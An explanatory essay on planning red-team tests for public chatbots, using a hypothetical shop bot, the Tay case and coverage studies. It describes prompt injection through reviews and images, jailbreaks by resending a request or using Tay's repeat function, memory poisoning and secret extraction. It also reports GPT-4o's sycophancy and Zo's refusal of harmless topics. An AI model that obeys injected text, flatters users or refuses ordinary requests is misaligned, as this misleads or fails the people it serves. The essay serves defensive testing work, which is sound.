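# Scoping red-teaming for abuse of public-facing chatbots before release

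## Public chatbots, misuse and adversarial testing

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. An early one, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, picked out key words in what people typed and answered with phrases Weizenbaum had prepared. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Because nobody writes their replies in advance, these chatbots are useful for requests that no one foresaw, but a developer cannot read through the possible replies before release.

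Some people will try to abuse a public-facing chatbot, for example to get free goods or to make it say something vile. Developers therefore have people attack the chatbot before release, which is called red-teaming. No team can try everything, so someone has to decide which attacks to try, on which version of the system, and for how long. These choices make up the scope of the test, which strongly affects what the test can find.

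### One message, from question to reply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, which turns an input into an output, from an AI system, which is the model together with everything that makes it usable, such as content filters and a chat window. A public-facing chatbot is a system that anyone can use, and it includes the place where its replies appear.

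A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen goods and has a help bot on its website. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Ordinary web software receives the message and looks up her account, and an input filter scans the text for forbidden content. The simplest way to misuse the bot at this stage is to word a request so that the filter misses it. An abuser who can open accounts freely can try as many wordings as he likes.

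The software then assembles the text that the model will continue. The shop's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, come first. They tell the model to be polite, discuss only the shop's goods and promise no refund after thirty days. The earlier turns of the conversation, the relevant page of the returns policy and the customer's message follow. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 testing operations at Microsoft, notes that models often struggle to distinguish the system's instructions from data that users supply. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. A customer can do it by writing a message that looks like an instruction from the shop. A stranger can also do it by planting such text in a product review that the bot will later fetch, in which case the person chatting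 may be the victim.

The model chooses each fragment of its reply partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a message once and comply when the same message is sent again. An abuser may therefore succeed just by resending a request. If the shop lets customers upload photographs of damage, an abuser can also put instructions in an image. Microsoft's testers examined one model that usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the instructions were in an image.

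To issue a refund, a model writes a request in an agreed format, and separate software, called a tool, looks up the order and makes the payment. Misuse of the tool costs the shop money or exposes another customer's address. Tools and the systems around them also have conventional software flaws that are unrelated to how a language model generates text. In a video-processing application, for example, the Microsoft team found an outdated component through which a crafted file could reach internal resources.

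An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. The filter may pass a sentence that is harmless on its own but harmful in context, such as "Yes, I agree" in response to an insult. Some bots also have a memory, where they keep notes for later conversations, and someone who plants a false note there can distort later replies. The place of publication determines who can read a reply. Only one person reads it in a private window, but if the shop also lets the bot reply to comments on its social media page, anyone can read those replies under the shop's name.

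### Misuse, malfunction and rude customers

Misuse, or abuse, is the use of a chatbot to cause harm or to make it say or do what its developer forbids. Bengio and colleagues define a narrower term, malicious use, which requires an intention to cause harm. The wider definition also covers a bored teenager who means no harm but gets a shop's chatbot to swear when the shop forbids it, so the shop's testers have to consider such users too.

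A chatbot malfunctions when it fails to operate as its developer or user intended, causing a wrong or harmful output or a disruption, even if nobody is trying to abuse it. For example, a shop's chatbot malfunctions if it tells a customer she has ninety days to return a kettle when she has thirty. If a customer who knows the rule words his messages so that the bot confirms ninety days, then shows the shop the transcript as proof, that is misuse, though both transcripts may end in the same sentence. The difference is the user's intent, which is hard to determine from logs. Bullwinkel and colleagues have their testers play both ordinary users and adversaries, and they think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to an adversary.

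A customer may swear at the bot while complaining about her kettle, or quote a slur that someone wrote on her parcel in order to report it. A bot that refuses to continue the conversation has failed her. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines a guardrail violation as either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. It can be hard to tell whether either has happened. In a NIST pilot, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 uncalibrated judgements on that question.

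A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit misuse. The shop's safeguards might include the model's training to refuse, the two filters, a cap on refunds per account and an employee who watches the logs. A jailbreak is a message, or a series of them, designed to get past safeguards and obtain what the system should refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic jailbreak techniques often work as well as methods that require full access to the model's internals, and sometimes better. They also cite theoretical and experimental work according to which, for any output a model has a non-zero chance of producing, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that holds for deployed systems, training a model to refuse makes jailbreaks harder but can't rule them out, and the shop has to judge whether the effort required outweighs what an abuser stands to gain.

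### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Red-teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, to find failures before real adversaries do. A 2023 United States executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, the term is used more loosely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points to a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated attack tools blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks. The most useful distinction is that red-teamers change their approach when the chatbot refuses a request, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts.

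Several other kinds of testing look similar from a distance. Each answers a question of its own about the shop's bot.

| Method | Question it answers | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can someone who is trying make the bot fail? | How often ordinary customers will meet the failure; attacks outside the team's scope or imagination |
| Benchmark evaluation | How does the bot score on a fixed set of prompts, against last month's version or a rival? | Failures that nobody put on the list |
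| User study or field test | What happens when ordinary customers do ordinary business with it? | What a determined abuser would do |
| Penetration test (an authorised break-in) | Can an intruder get into the shop's servers, accounts or data? | Vile or false replies from software that is running exactly as built |
| Bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report flaws) | What can outsiders find if the shop rewards them? | Flaws that the rules exclude, or that finders prefer to keep or post online |
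| Monitoring after release | What are people doing with the bot now? | Any abuse before its first occurrence |

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that used fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing to assess seven applications from five organisations. In one task, the applications had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless stand-in for withholding private or dangerous information. The fixed test consisted of three questions about the series *Friends*. The red team was told to make the application either reveal the plot or withhold innocent facts. The field testers tried to learn about a series without reading spoilers.

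Annotators' judgements of the dialogues contributed to scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning higher risk. In NIST's example results, the television application scored 2.29 on the fixed questions and 3.75 under red-teaming, while a meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed questions and 3.74 under red-teaming. These scores concern how valid and reliable the answers were, which is broader than misuse. The television application also had only three fixed questions and the meal planner eight, so a single bad answer could change a score considerably. Still, the results suggest that neither method can replace the other. A developer who had only red-teamed the meal planner would have underestimated the problems that the fixed questions revealed.

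Non-experts can also do red-teaming. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which members of the public test a system under controlled conditions and find uses and failures that specialists would not think of, including failures across cultures and languages.

Researchers disagree about how separate red-teaming and penetration testing should be. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, want to merge them, because a chatbot is a model inside many layers of ordinary software and attackers target the weakest layer. They also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. For a public chatbot, the case for testing the whole system looks stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which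 an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of their fragments, a weakness that testers could not have found by conversing with the model.

### Two threat models for one bot

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what they cannot do. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) contains an unusually explicit one. The defender places a secret in the system prompt. The attacker is a user who can send any message, switch languages and react to refusals, but who has no access to the model's internals. The attack succeeds only when the exact secret appears in a reply, so a reply that gave the secret with one letter changed would not count as a leak. Tools, memory and harmful content are out of scope, so the leak rate in the title does not measure how readily the same models would write hate speech.

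Suppose the shop's head of security has in mind a dishonest customer who wants a refund the shop does not owe him. He has one account, one real order and one evening. He cannot access the order database directly, and he gains nothing by embarrassing the shop, so testing the bot's public replies can wait. A test built on this threat model needs a working copy of the refund tool, invented orders and testers who know the returns policy thoroughly. A failure is a payment outside the policy or a written promise of one, and the shop can check the payments in a ledger.

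The head of marketing worries about a prankster who wants a screenshot of the shop's bot insulting a religion. He has all weekend and opens new accounts as fast as the shop closes the old ones. Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot released in 2016, faced similar users. To test for this kind of abuse, the testers need the bot's replies to appear on the public page, and the text the model receives has to include other people's comments. The refund tool can stay switched off because the prankster doesn't care about refunds. One published sentence is enough for a failure, so someone has to write down beforehand which sentences count.

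Both tests are reasonable, and the bot could pass either one and fail the other. The threat model also determines whether a given reply matters. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores how easily an attacker could find the same content with a web search. If the shop's bot explained how to pick a lock, a burglar would gain almost nothing, but the prankster would have the screenshot he wanted.

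### What a test leaves out

The scope of a test is the written decision on what it covers: the version of the system, the harms, the attackers, the entry points, the amount of effort and what counts as a failure. In computer security, testers and owners settle these before the work starts, in a document called the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues drew on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in computer security, and report that none of the AI papers mentioned such a preparatory stage. The review covered research papers rather than company test plans, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

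Testers cannot try everything before release. If the shop gives four testers two forty-hour weeks each, and a careful conversation takes ten minutes, they can hold 1,920 conversations. Testing ten forbidden topics in five languages through four entry points makes 200 combinations, which leaves fewer than ten conversations for each. Bengio and colleagues call settings like this open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. They warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, and that results can depend on the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

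A developer can deliberately exclude some tests and give a reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues see little point in attacking a small model with encoded messages that it cannot decode. Their team also tested one of Microsoft's models, Phi-3.5, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that refusals from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Languages with less written material still need study. A developer that skips Dutch because of this result is relying on evidence about someone else's model, but it can record its reason and revisit it later.

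Nobody writes such a note for an accidental omission. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most testing remains limited to English. It seems unlikely that every team testing only in English has considered whether to include other languages. In the shop, the heads of security and marketing may each assume that the other's testers are trying the photograph upload, so nobody tests it.

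## The Tay case

Microsoft opened its chatbot Tay to the public in March 2016. Within hours, users had got Tay to praise Hitler and insult real people by name, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours. Two days after the launch, the company admitted an oversight. It had tested Tay beforehand and later listed its preparations, but it never specified what it had missed. Much of the familiar story therefore comes from outsiders, and the evidence for it is uneven.

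### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay imitated the slang of an American woman aged 18 to 24. According to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft released it on the morning of 23 March on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, for research on "conversational understanding". *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes a bot that told jokes, played games and commented on photographs, and that Microsoft had trained partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians. The paper counts more than 93,000 tweets in the short time Tay was active, which is close to a hundred a minute.

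Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, gives a detailed timeline. At 11:00 someone opened a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they provoked Tay more or less at random. This amused them but, in Thomas's judgement, did not corrupt the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found a function that made Tay repeat any text on request. Five minutes later someone posted instructions for using it on /pol/.

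BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark from Tay. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by using Tay's repeat function. Others sent pictures of Hitler to a feature that circled a face in a photograph and captioned it.

Gizmodo reported that Tay signed off around midnight with a tweet about needing sleep. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst messages. About a week later, its staff switched Tay back on by mistake. According to Know Your Meme, the account sent 4,200 tweets in fifteen minutes before they shut it down again.

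### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's account of the cause changed within two days. Its first statement, which Snopes (2016) and Ingram (2016) both quote, pointed to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On the Thursday a spokesperson also told a trade magazine of a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On the Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published the fullest account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which said that a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Lee did not give learning as the cause. An outsider cannot determine from the terms "commenting skills" and "vulnerability" which part of the system failed.

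Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that he did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked.

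Some outside evidence supports Lee's list. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave almost identical, inoffensive replies to questions about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. The Washington Post read these replies as a sign that staff were stepping in during the day, while Thomas attributed them to a rule that developers had written to deter trolls. Both explanations imply that someone at Microsoft had thought about hostile users.

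It is harder to tell how much of the testing was hostile. User studies reveal little about determined abusers, however diverse the participants, and a stress test meant to make conversation pleasant may reveal no more. Lee did not say how many testers there were, which abuses they tried, or whether anyone made a sustained attempt to get Tay to say something vile. His post therefore supports the claim that Microsoft considered several kinds of abuse, but not that it tested Tay against determined abusers. More generally, a developer can cover a kind of abuse but miss a particular route to it. Tay's refusal followed by its repetition is a small example.

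### The repeat function, learning and the forums

The evidence is strongest for the repeat function. Several reporters described it independently, and the examples in BuzzFeed News show the request directly before the offensive reply. The Washington Post attributed many, but not all, of the worst replies to it. The proportion is unknown because the press relied heavily on screenshots that the pranksters had chosen and could crop. Thomas warned that a screenshot without the request did not prove there had been no request.

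The function's origin is less clear. BuzzFeed's reporter called it a game, which suggests that Microsoft put it there on purpose. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* draws on Thomas's work to argue that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, and that ordinary quality control should have removed it. Thomas admitted that he had no access to Tay's code or test results, so this remains a guess. If the guess is right, it would matter to testers, because the people who planned Tay's tests may not have known that the function existed.

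Many accounts also say that users taught Tay to be racist. Thomas made this claim in his original post but withdrew it in an update, after he searched for text that users had planted and found no case of Tay using it later. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, wrote that Tay drew on users' racist remarks when it answered other people, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presented this as settled. Microsoft did design Tay to learn from conversations, and the company's first statement fits the theory.

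Believers in the theory that users taught Tay to be offensive usually cite its answer to a harmless question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the program had just assembled a sentence badly from a large body of text. A reporter for MIT Technology Review also received an obscene remark about a pop singer with little provocation. These replies show that Tay could be offensive without being asked to repeat a user's words, but they don't show that users had taught it anything that day. Evidence of learning would be a phrase that was absent from Tay's replies before users supplied it and appeared afterwards in replies to other people. The many retellings of the story add no such evidence. Microsoft's logs could settle the matter, but until then learning is a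 plausible contributor to Tay's behaviour.

There is good evidence that the forums played a role. Gizmodo found numerous 4chan threads about provoking Tay, and Neff and Nagy cite a technology writer who reported that users of 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan, shared screenshots and explained how to use the repeat function. It is more doubtful that this was a "coordinated" attack. Walker thought Microsoft had mistaken a spontaneous crowd for a plot, and quoted a Twitter user who said that posting silly things at a chatbot takes no coordination. BuzzFeed's reporter also described people joining in simply because they had seen it work.

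The clearest sign of organisation is a 4chan post that, according to IEEE Spectrum, linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with hateful language. None of these reports identifies a leader, an agreed plan or a division of tasks. They support Microsoft's word "coordinated" only in the sense that people with a common aim shared what worked, not that they planned the attack together. The sharing is what matters to a tester because, on Thomas's timeline, it made one person's accidental find available to an entire forum in five minutes.

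### Forty million users in China

Lee explained that Tay followed from the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014. He wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users. Even the lower figure is far more people than any company could recruit for a test, so it understandably reassured Microsoft.

A large user base is good evidence of how a chatbot handles the things its users do. People talked to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and someone looking for comfort has no reason to look for a function that makes the bot repeat slurs. XiaoIce also ran on social networks that were less public than Twitter, as Neff and Nagy note, so a prankster who got an outrageous reply would have had a smaller audience.

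Another difference between the two bots is that censors watch Chinese social media closely and users there can lose their accounts. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in a Santa Clara University comparison of the bots, offered the intuition that this may have protected XiaoIce from the people most likely to abuse it. If so, XiaoIce's good record was partly due to conditions that Microsoft could not reproduce on Twitter. The bots also differed in language and persona, and it is unclear whether XiaoIce could repeat text on request, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

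Motherboard criticised Lee for citing XiaoIce when Twitter was already notorious for abusive language. But Lee said XiaoIce had raised the question of whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture, and XiaoIce was reasonable evidence on that. The record of other automated accounts on open, English-language sites would have been a better guide to misuse.

### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

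That record was poor, and a Washington Post article republished by NDTV gives several examples. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made an online game, Bot or Not?, with a bot that reused phrases from its conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, a handful of users flooded the bot with racist messages. When Garvan next said hello to it, it answered with a slur.

In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign that automatically turned unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. A staff member at the news site Gawker realised that the company's account would republish a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan. Gawker then built a bot to feed it passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account published several before the campaign ended. Neff and Nagy record that Tay repeated the same slogan when a user asked. A tester who remembered the Coca-Cola campaign could have checked in a minute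 whether Tay would repeat the slogan.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have expected to be surprised, even if it could not have anticipated this particular attack. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. In their view, such software always has a vulnerability of this sort because its developers cannot be confident about how it will behave after release, so developers should expect trouble. They recommend that developers first let such systems learn in a controlled setting, submit them to something like a university's ethics review board, and test them for longer than ordinary software.

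They also criticise Microsoft's monitoring. If people had checked Tay's output during its first day, they argue, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets and the attackers would have had no audience. Microsoft could probably have afforded this. At a hundred tweets a minute and six seconds to read each one, it would have needed about ten reviewers on duty at a time, and more in busy hours. The drawback is that review would have slowed the replies of a bot that was supposed to chat.

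Lee answered that developers "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that they have to work with many people, often in public, and improve step by step. Miller and colleagues also accept that nobody can know everything such a system will do, but they conclude that its developers should test it thoroughly before exposing it to the public. The Coca-Cola episode suggests that the misuse of Tay was quite predictable, even though no developer can predict every misuse. The argument for some learning in public is worth considering, but it therefore does little to defend Tay's release.

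Miller and colleagues' argument also has a weakness, because it depends on Tay being learning software. The best-supported cause of Tay's failure is a function that repeated text without learning anything. If that function caused most of the damage, a version of Tay that never learned would have failed in much the same way. Microsoft's mistake would then have been more ordinary, and easier to catch, than Miller and colleagues suppose.

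Other specialists also criticized Microsoft. Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, wrote that the company "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was better than Tay. *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) did credit Microsoft with owning its mistake. Azeem Azhar told MIT Technology Review that Tay should have had filters from the start so that it could refuse to respond to words such as "genocide". Tay evidently had some filters, so it is more useful to ask whether they also checked text that Tay was repeating.

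Neff and Nagy studied how people reacted to Tay, not why it failed. In the 1,000 tweets they read, people tended to see Tay either as a victim of bad users or as a threat to humanity. Neff and Nagy reject both views, along with Lee's emphasis on the attackers, because a bot's behavior depends on both its design and its users. The users' role does not excuse Microsoft. A laboratory cannot reproduce Twitter, but a developer chooses whom to invite to its tests, and Microsoft could have invited a few people who were good at being abusive.

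### Zo and Lee Luda

Microsoft prepared for provocation when it released Tay's successor, Zo, later in 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about contentious subjects such as politics and religion, and left if a user persisted. Blocking subjects makes it harder to get a shocking opinion out of a bot, but it doesn't protect against an insult that mentions none of them. It might also close an ordinary user's harmless conversation, such as one about her church choir, which is also a failure under NIST's definition.

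In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Users of online forums soon began sharing ways to draw it into sexual conversation, much as 4chan users had shared ways to abuse Tay. Scatter Lab withdrew the bot in January 2021, after it had also made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. The hostility seems to have come from the bot's training data, which included private messages from users of the company's dating-advice app. Some of the remarks were answers to simple questions that a tester could easily have asked.

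## Covering kinds of abuse and covering attacks

Microsoft may well have prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse and still missed the attack that occurred. A kind of abuse is a category of harm, such as hate speech or refund fraud, while an attack is a specific way of causing that harm, involving certain features, steps and users. A developer can therefore test every kind of abuse on its list without trying most of the possible attacks.

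Coverage is the share of relevant cases that testers have tried. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, uses the word for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", which it treats as the main aim of red-teaming. To measure coverage, a developer has to define what it is counting. Coverage of kinds of abuse is easy to calculate because the developer wrote the list. Nobody can list every wording and order of steps, so coverage of attack paths is much harder to calculate, and in practice testers approximate it with a grid.

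### A small grid

Suppose the kitchen shop lists four harms, four features through which people can reach its bot, and three attackers: a dishonest customer with one order, a prankster with endless accounts, and a rival who plants text in product reviews. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, or cells. The testers run one test for each harm. The table shows which attacker they play and which feature they use in each test.

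| Harm | Typed chat | Photo upload | Product reviews | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a religion | Prankster | – | – | – |
| Refund outside the policy | – | Customer | – | – |
| Another customer's address | – | – | Rival | – |
| Unsafe advice about a pressure cooker | – | – | – | Prankster |

Every harm, feature and attacker appears in at least one test, so the shop could truthfully report 100% coverage for each of the three. Yet its testers have tried only 4 of the 48 combinations of harm, feature and attacker, or about 8%. Nobody has checked whether the prankster can get the bot to insult a religion in a public comment, which is what the head of marketing feared.

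Some of the empty cells may represent impossible combinations. If the bot cannot issue refunds from the comments page, the shop can strike out those three cells and note why. Even if it strikes out twelve, 32 of the remaining 36 are empty. One test also doesn't fully cover a cell, since the prankster can ask for his insult in many ways.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) made such a grid in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorting attacks on language models from 932 papers by four targets and six techniques. Three well-known public benchmarks together covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. None tested attacks that disrupt a service or run up its costs, so that row was empty. HarmBench, one of the three, contains 510 harmful behaviours, all in a single row.

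The result depends heavily on what one counts. The 6 filled cells hold about 80% of the attack types in the collection, because researchers have published most on the areas the benchmarks already cover. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure of 25%, because the amount of research on an attack is a poor guide to its danger. That seems right for a developer, since attackers don't choose methods by how much has been published on them. Companies' private tests may well fill some of the cells that public benchmarks leave empty.

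### Five ways to miss an attack

The simplest way to miss a kind of abuse is to leave it off the list of harms to test. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic (too eager to please and agree with its users), then soon withdrew the update. OpenAI admitted that none of its checks before deployment had specifically tracked sycophancy. More tests of the listed harms would not have helped. This was a malfunction, not misuse, but a list can omit a form of misuse in the same way. The developer needs suggestions from outside, such as complaints about similar products, and testers who are free to report anything that seems wrong. Critics cited in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* complain that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name.

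A developer can also list a harm but fail to test the attack that works. Tay declined to make an anti-Semitic remark and then repeated one on request. Testing each listed harm through each feature would have caught this. In the shop's table, that means sixteen tests instead of four.

Features that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the shop's bot remembers the nickname a customer prefers, and greets people by name when it answers public comments. One tester checks the memory in a private chat, another checks the greetings with ordinary names, and neither finds a problem. Then a prankster saves a slur as his nickname, and the bot publishes it when it answers his comment. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe the general problem, in which a program may work whenever an input triggers only one of two instructions but fail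 whenever an input triggers both.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, looked for such gaps in tests of prompt injection. They described each attack by nine properties with two possible values each, for instance whether the planted instruction is visible to the user. Any two properties can combine in four ways, which gives 144 pairings. The nine benchmarks they examined covered the single properties broadly but left 19 pairings (13%) untested. The team then rewrote 40 existing test cases so that each had three chosen properties at once. A recent model with no added defence resisted all 40 originals but failed on 7 of the rewritten cases (17.5%). The team had picked a model that did perfectly on the originals, so its score could only stay the same or fall, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the combination from that of each property. It does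 show that a perfect score on one set of cases may not carry over to close variants.

Testing every pair takes far fewer tests than testing every combination of harm, feature and attacker. The shop's grid contains 40 pairs: 16 of a harm with a feature, 12 of a harm with an attacker and 12 of a feature with an attacker. Sixteen tests can cover them all if the testers put one attacker in each square of the harm-by-feature table so that all three attackers appear in every row and column. *ASTRAL* (2025), an automated testing tool, uses this kind of method to choose prompts that vary in harm category and writing style, among other things. Testers can still miss an attack that needs one particular combination of harm, feature and attacker, because 32 of the 48 combinations remain untested.

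Testers sometimes identify the right harm and the right feature but fail to consider who the attacker might be. For example, a shop may check that a stranger cannot get a customer's address from its chatbot, but not whether her former husband can. He knows her birthday, her old address and probably what she ordered, so he can answer the bot's security questions. To catch this, the team has to ask who would want to cause each harm and what that person would already know. It also helps to hire testers whose lives differ from the developers'.

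Finally, a company may release a product, or leave it on the market, even after someone finds the failure. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. According to Fortune (2024), he alleged that the prompt "car accident" alone tended to produce some pictures that included a sexually objectified woman. His letter, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, also alleged that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI acknowledged something similar. Some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in its trials liked the update.

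The developer needs a rule, agreed before the results come in, about which findings delay a release and who decides, because more testing does not fix a known failure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests and repeating them after every change to the system. These tests would show whether a repair had worked and whether a later update had undone it, but they achieve little unless someone has the authority to stop a release when a test fails.

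### Teachers who tested their own chatbots

Companies seldom publish what testers tried or what users later did, so the two can rarely be compared. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares them for chatbots built by 87 people working in higher education. The builders were taking an online course about AI and made 214 bots, most of them for students. The platform kept the bots' instructions and all their conversations, 17,407 messages in total. Thirty-six bots reached end users, who held 902 conversations with them between February 2025 and July 2026.

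A language model labelled each user message as ordinary or adversarial and recorded the intent behind the adversarial ones. One of the researchers checked a tenth of the labels. Agreement on individual messages was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For each intent that appeared after a bot's release, the researchers then checked whether the builder had already tried it on that bot.

The builders had tried 91% of these combinations for ordinary use, but 6 of 23, or 26%, for adversarial use. Four of those six probed the bot's boundaries, leaving two for all other adversarial uses, such as getting the bot to write an essay or help hide that a machine had written it. A single attempt counted as covering an intent, however many ways there were to pursue it, so the builders probably covered an even smaller share of attack paths.

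The most telling failure was answer dumping, in which a bot meant to coach a student gives the answer instead. It made up 38% of the failures in end users' conversations and 4% of those in the builders' own. In 92% of the end users' cases, the bot's instructions already told it not to give direct answers. The builders had anticipated the harm, but they had tried asking for answers on only 2 of the 8 bots where users later did so. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers testing their own bots naturally act like the cooperative student they teach for rather than one looking for a shortcut.

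Bots whose builders tested more did not fail less often. The rank correlation between the number of test-like conversations and the failure rate was 0.05 (p = 0.79, n = 36), where 0 means no relation and −1 would mean that more testing always went with fewer failures. Testing could still have a moderate benefit, because with only 36 bots, a rough calculation gives a range of about −0.3 to 0.4 for the true correlation. Builders of more difficult bots may also have tested more, which would hide a benefit. Xiao and colleagues favour the explanation that the builders tested the wrong things. This fits the other findings well, but users probed only 14 of the bots adversarially, too few to confirm it.

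The builders were also amateurs. Half of those who tested a bot at all held only a few conversations with it, and 27 of the 214 bots still had the platform's unedited template as their instructions. The harms were those of a classroom, where the typical adversary is a student who wants the bot to do the homework. Because the links to the bots were anonymous, one persistent student could account for several conversations. A company's testers should do better than 26%, and that figure is not a sound estimate for commercial chatbots. But professionals can also make the mistake of testing a rule only with the request they had in mind when they wrote it.

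### "We tested every category, so we are prepared"

Developers seldom spell out the reasoning behind this claim. It needs something like five premises:

1. The list contains every kind of abuse that matters.
2. The testers tried at least one case of each kind.
3. The bot passed all these tests, if necessary after repairs.
4. A bot that passes one case of a kind will pass the others.
5. The bot that the public uses behaves like the one that was tested.

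If all five claims were true, the bot would withstand every abuse that matters. Records can show that the testers tried each kind of abuse and that the bot passed, and a developer can take care to release the version it tested. The list of kinds may well be incomplete, as OpenAI's was. But the inference would fail even with a complete list, because a bot that passes one case of a kind may fail others.

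Software researchers have known about this problem for decades. Hamlet and Taylor call a category homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One test is enough for a homogeneous category, but in practice categories hardly ever are homogeneous. Harm categories are especially unlikely to be. "Hate speech" covers a typed request for a slur, a slur in a photograph and a slur saved as a nickname. These cases have the same result, but they go through different parts of the system, and whether the bot resists depends on which parts are involved.

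Narrower categories help up to a point. Hamlet and Taylor show that anyone who knew that the categories were perfectly homogeneous would be close to a proof that the program is correct, and would hardly need to test it. With chatbots, even a category containing one exact message can be mixed, because the chatbot's replies to that message vary.

Test planners could fairly answer that they have to divide their hours somehow, and that categories are the best way anyone has found. Without a list, testers tend to test whatever they find easy or amusing. Hamlet and Taylor themselves call testing by category an essential part of software development. They think it is the only way to look for rare catastrophes, which random tests would almost never find.

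Mathematics also supports using categories. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews proofs that, under certain conditions, dividing tests among categories in proportion to their size is at least as likely to find a failure as choosing tests at random, wherever the failures are. Suppose the shop's bot could receive only 100 different requests, 90 about orders and 10 about photographs, and would fail on 10 of them. The testers can run only ten tests.

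| How the testers divide ten tests | All ten failures among the order requests | All ten failures among the photograph requests |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| In proportion: nine and one | 65.4% | 100% |
| Equally: five and five | 44.5% | 100% |

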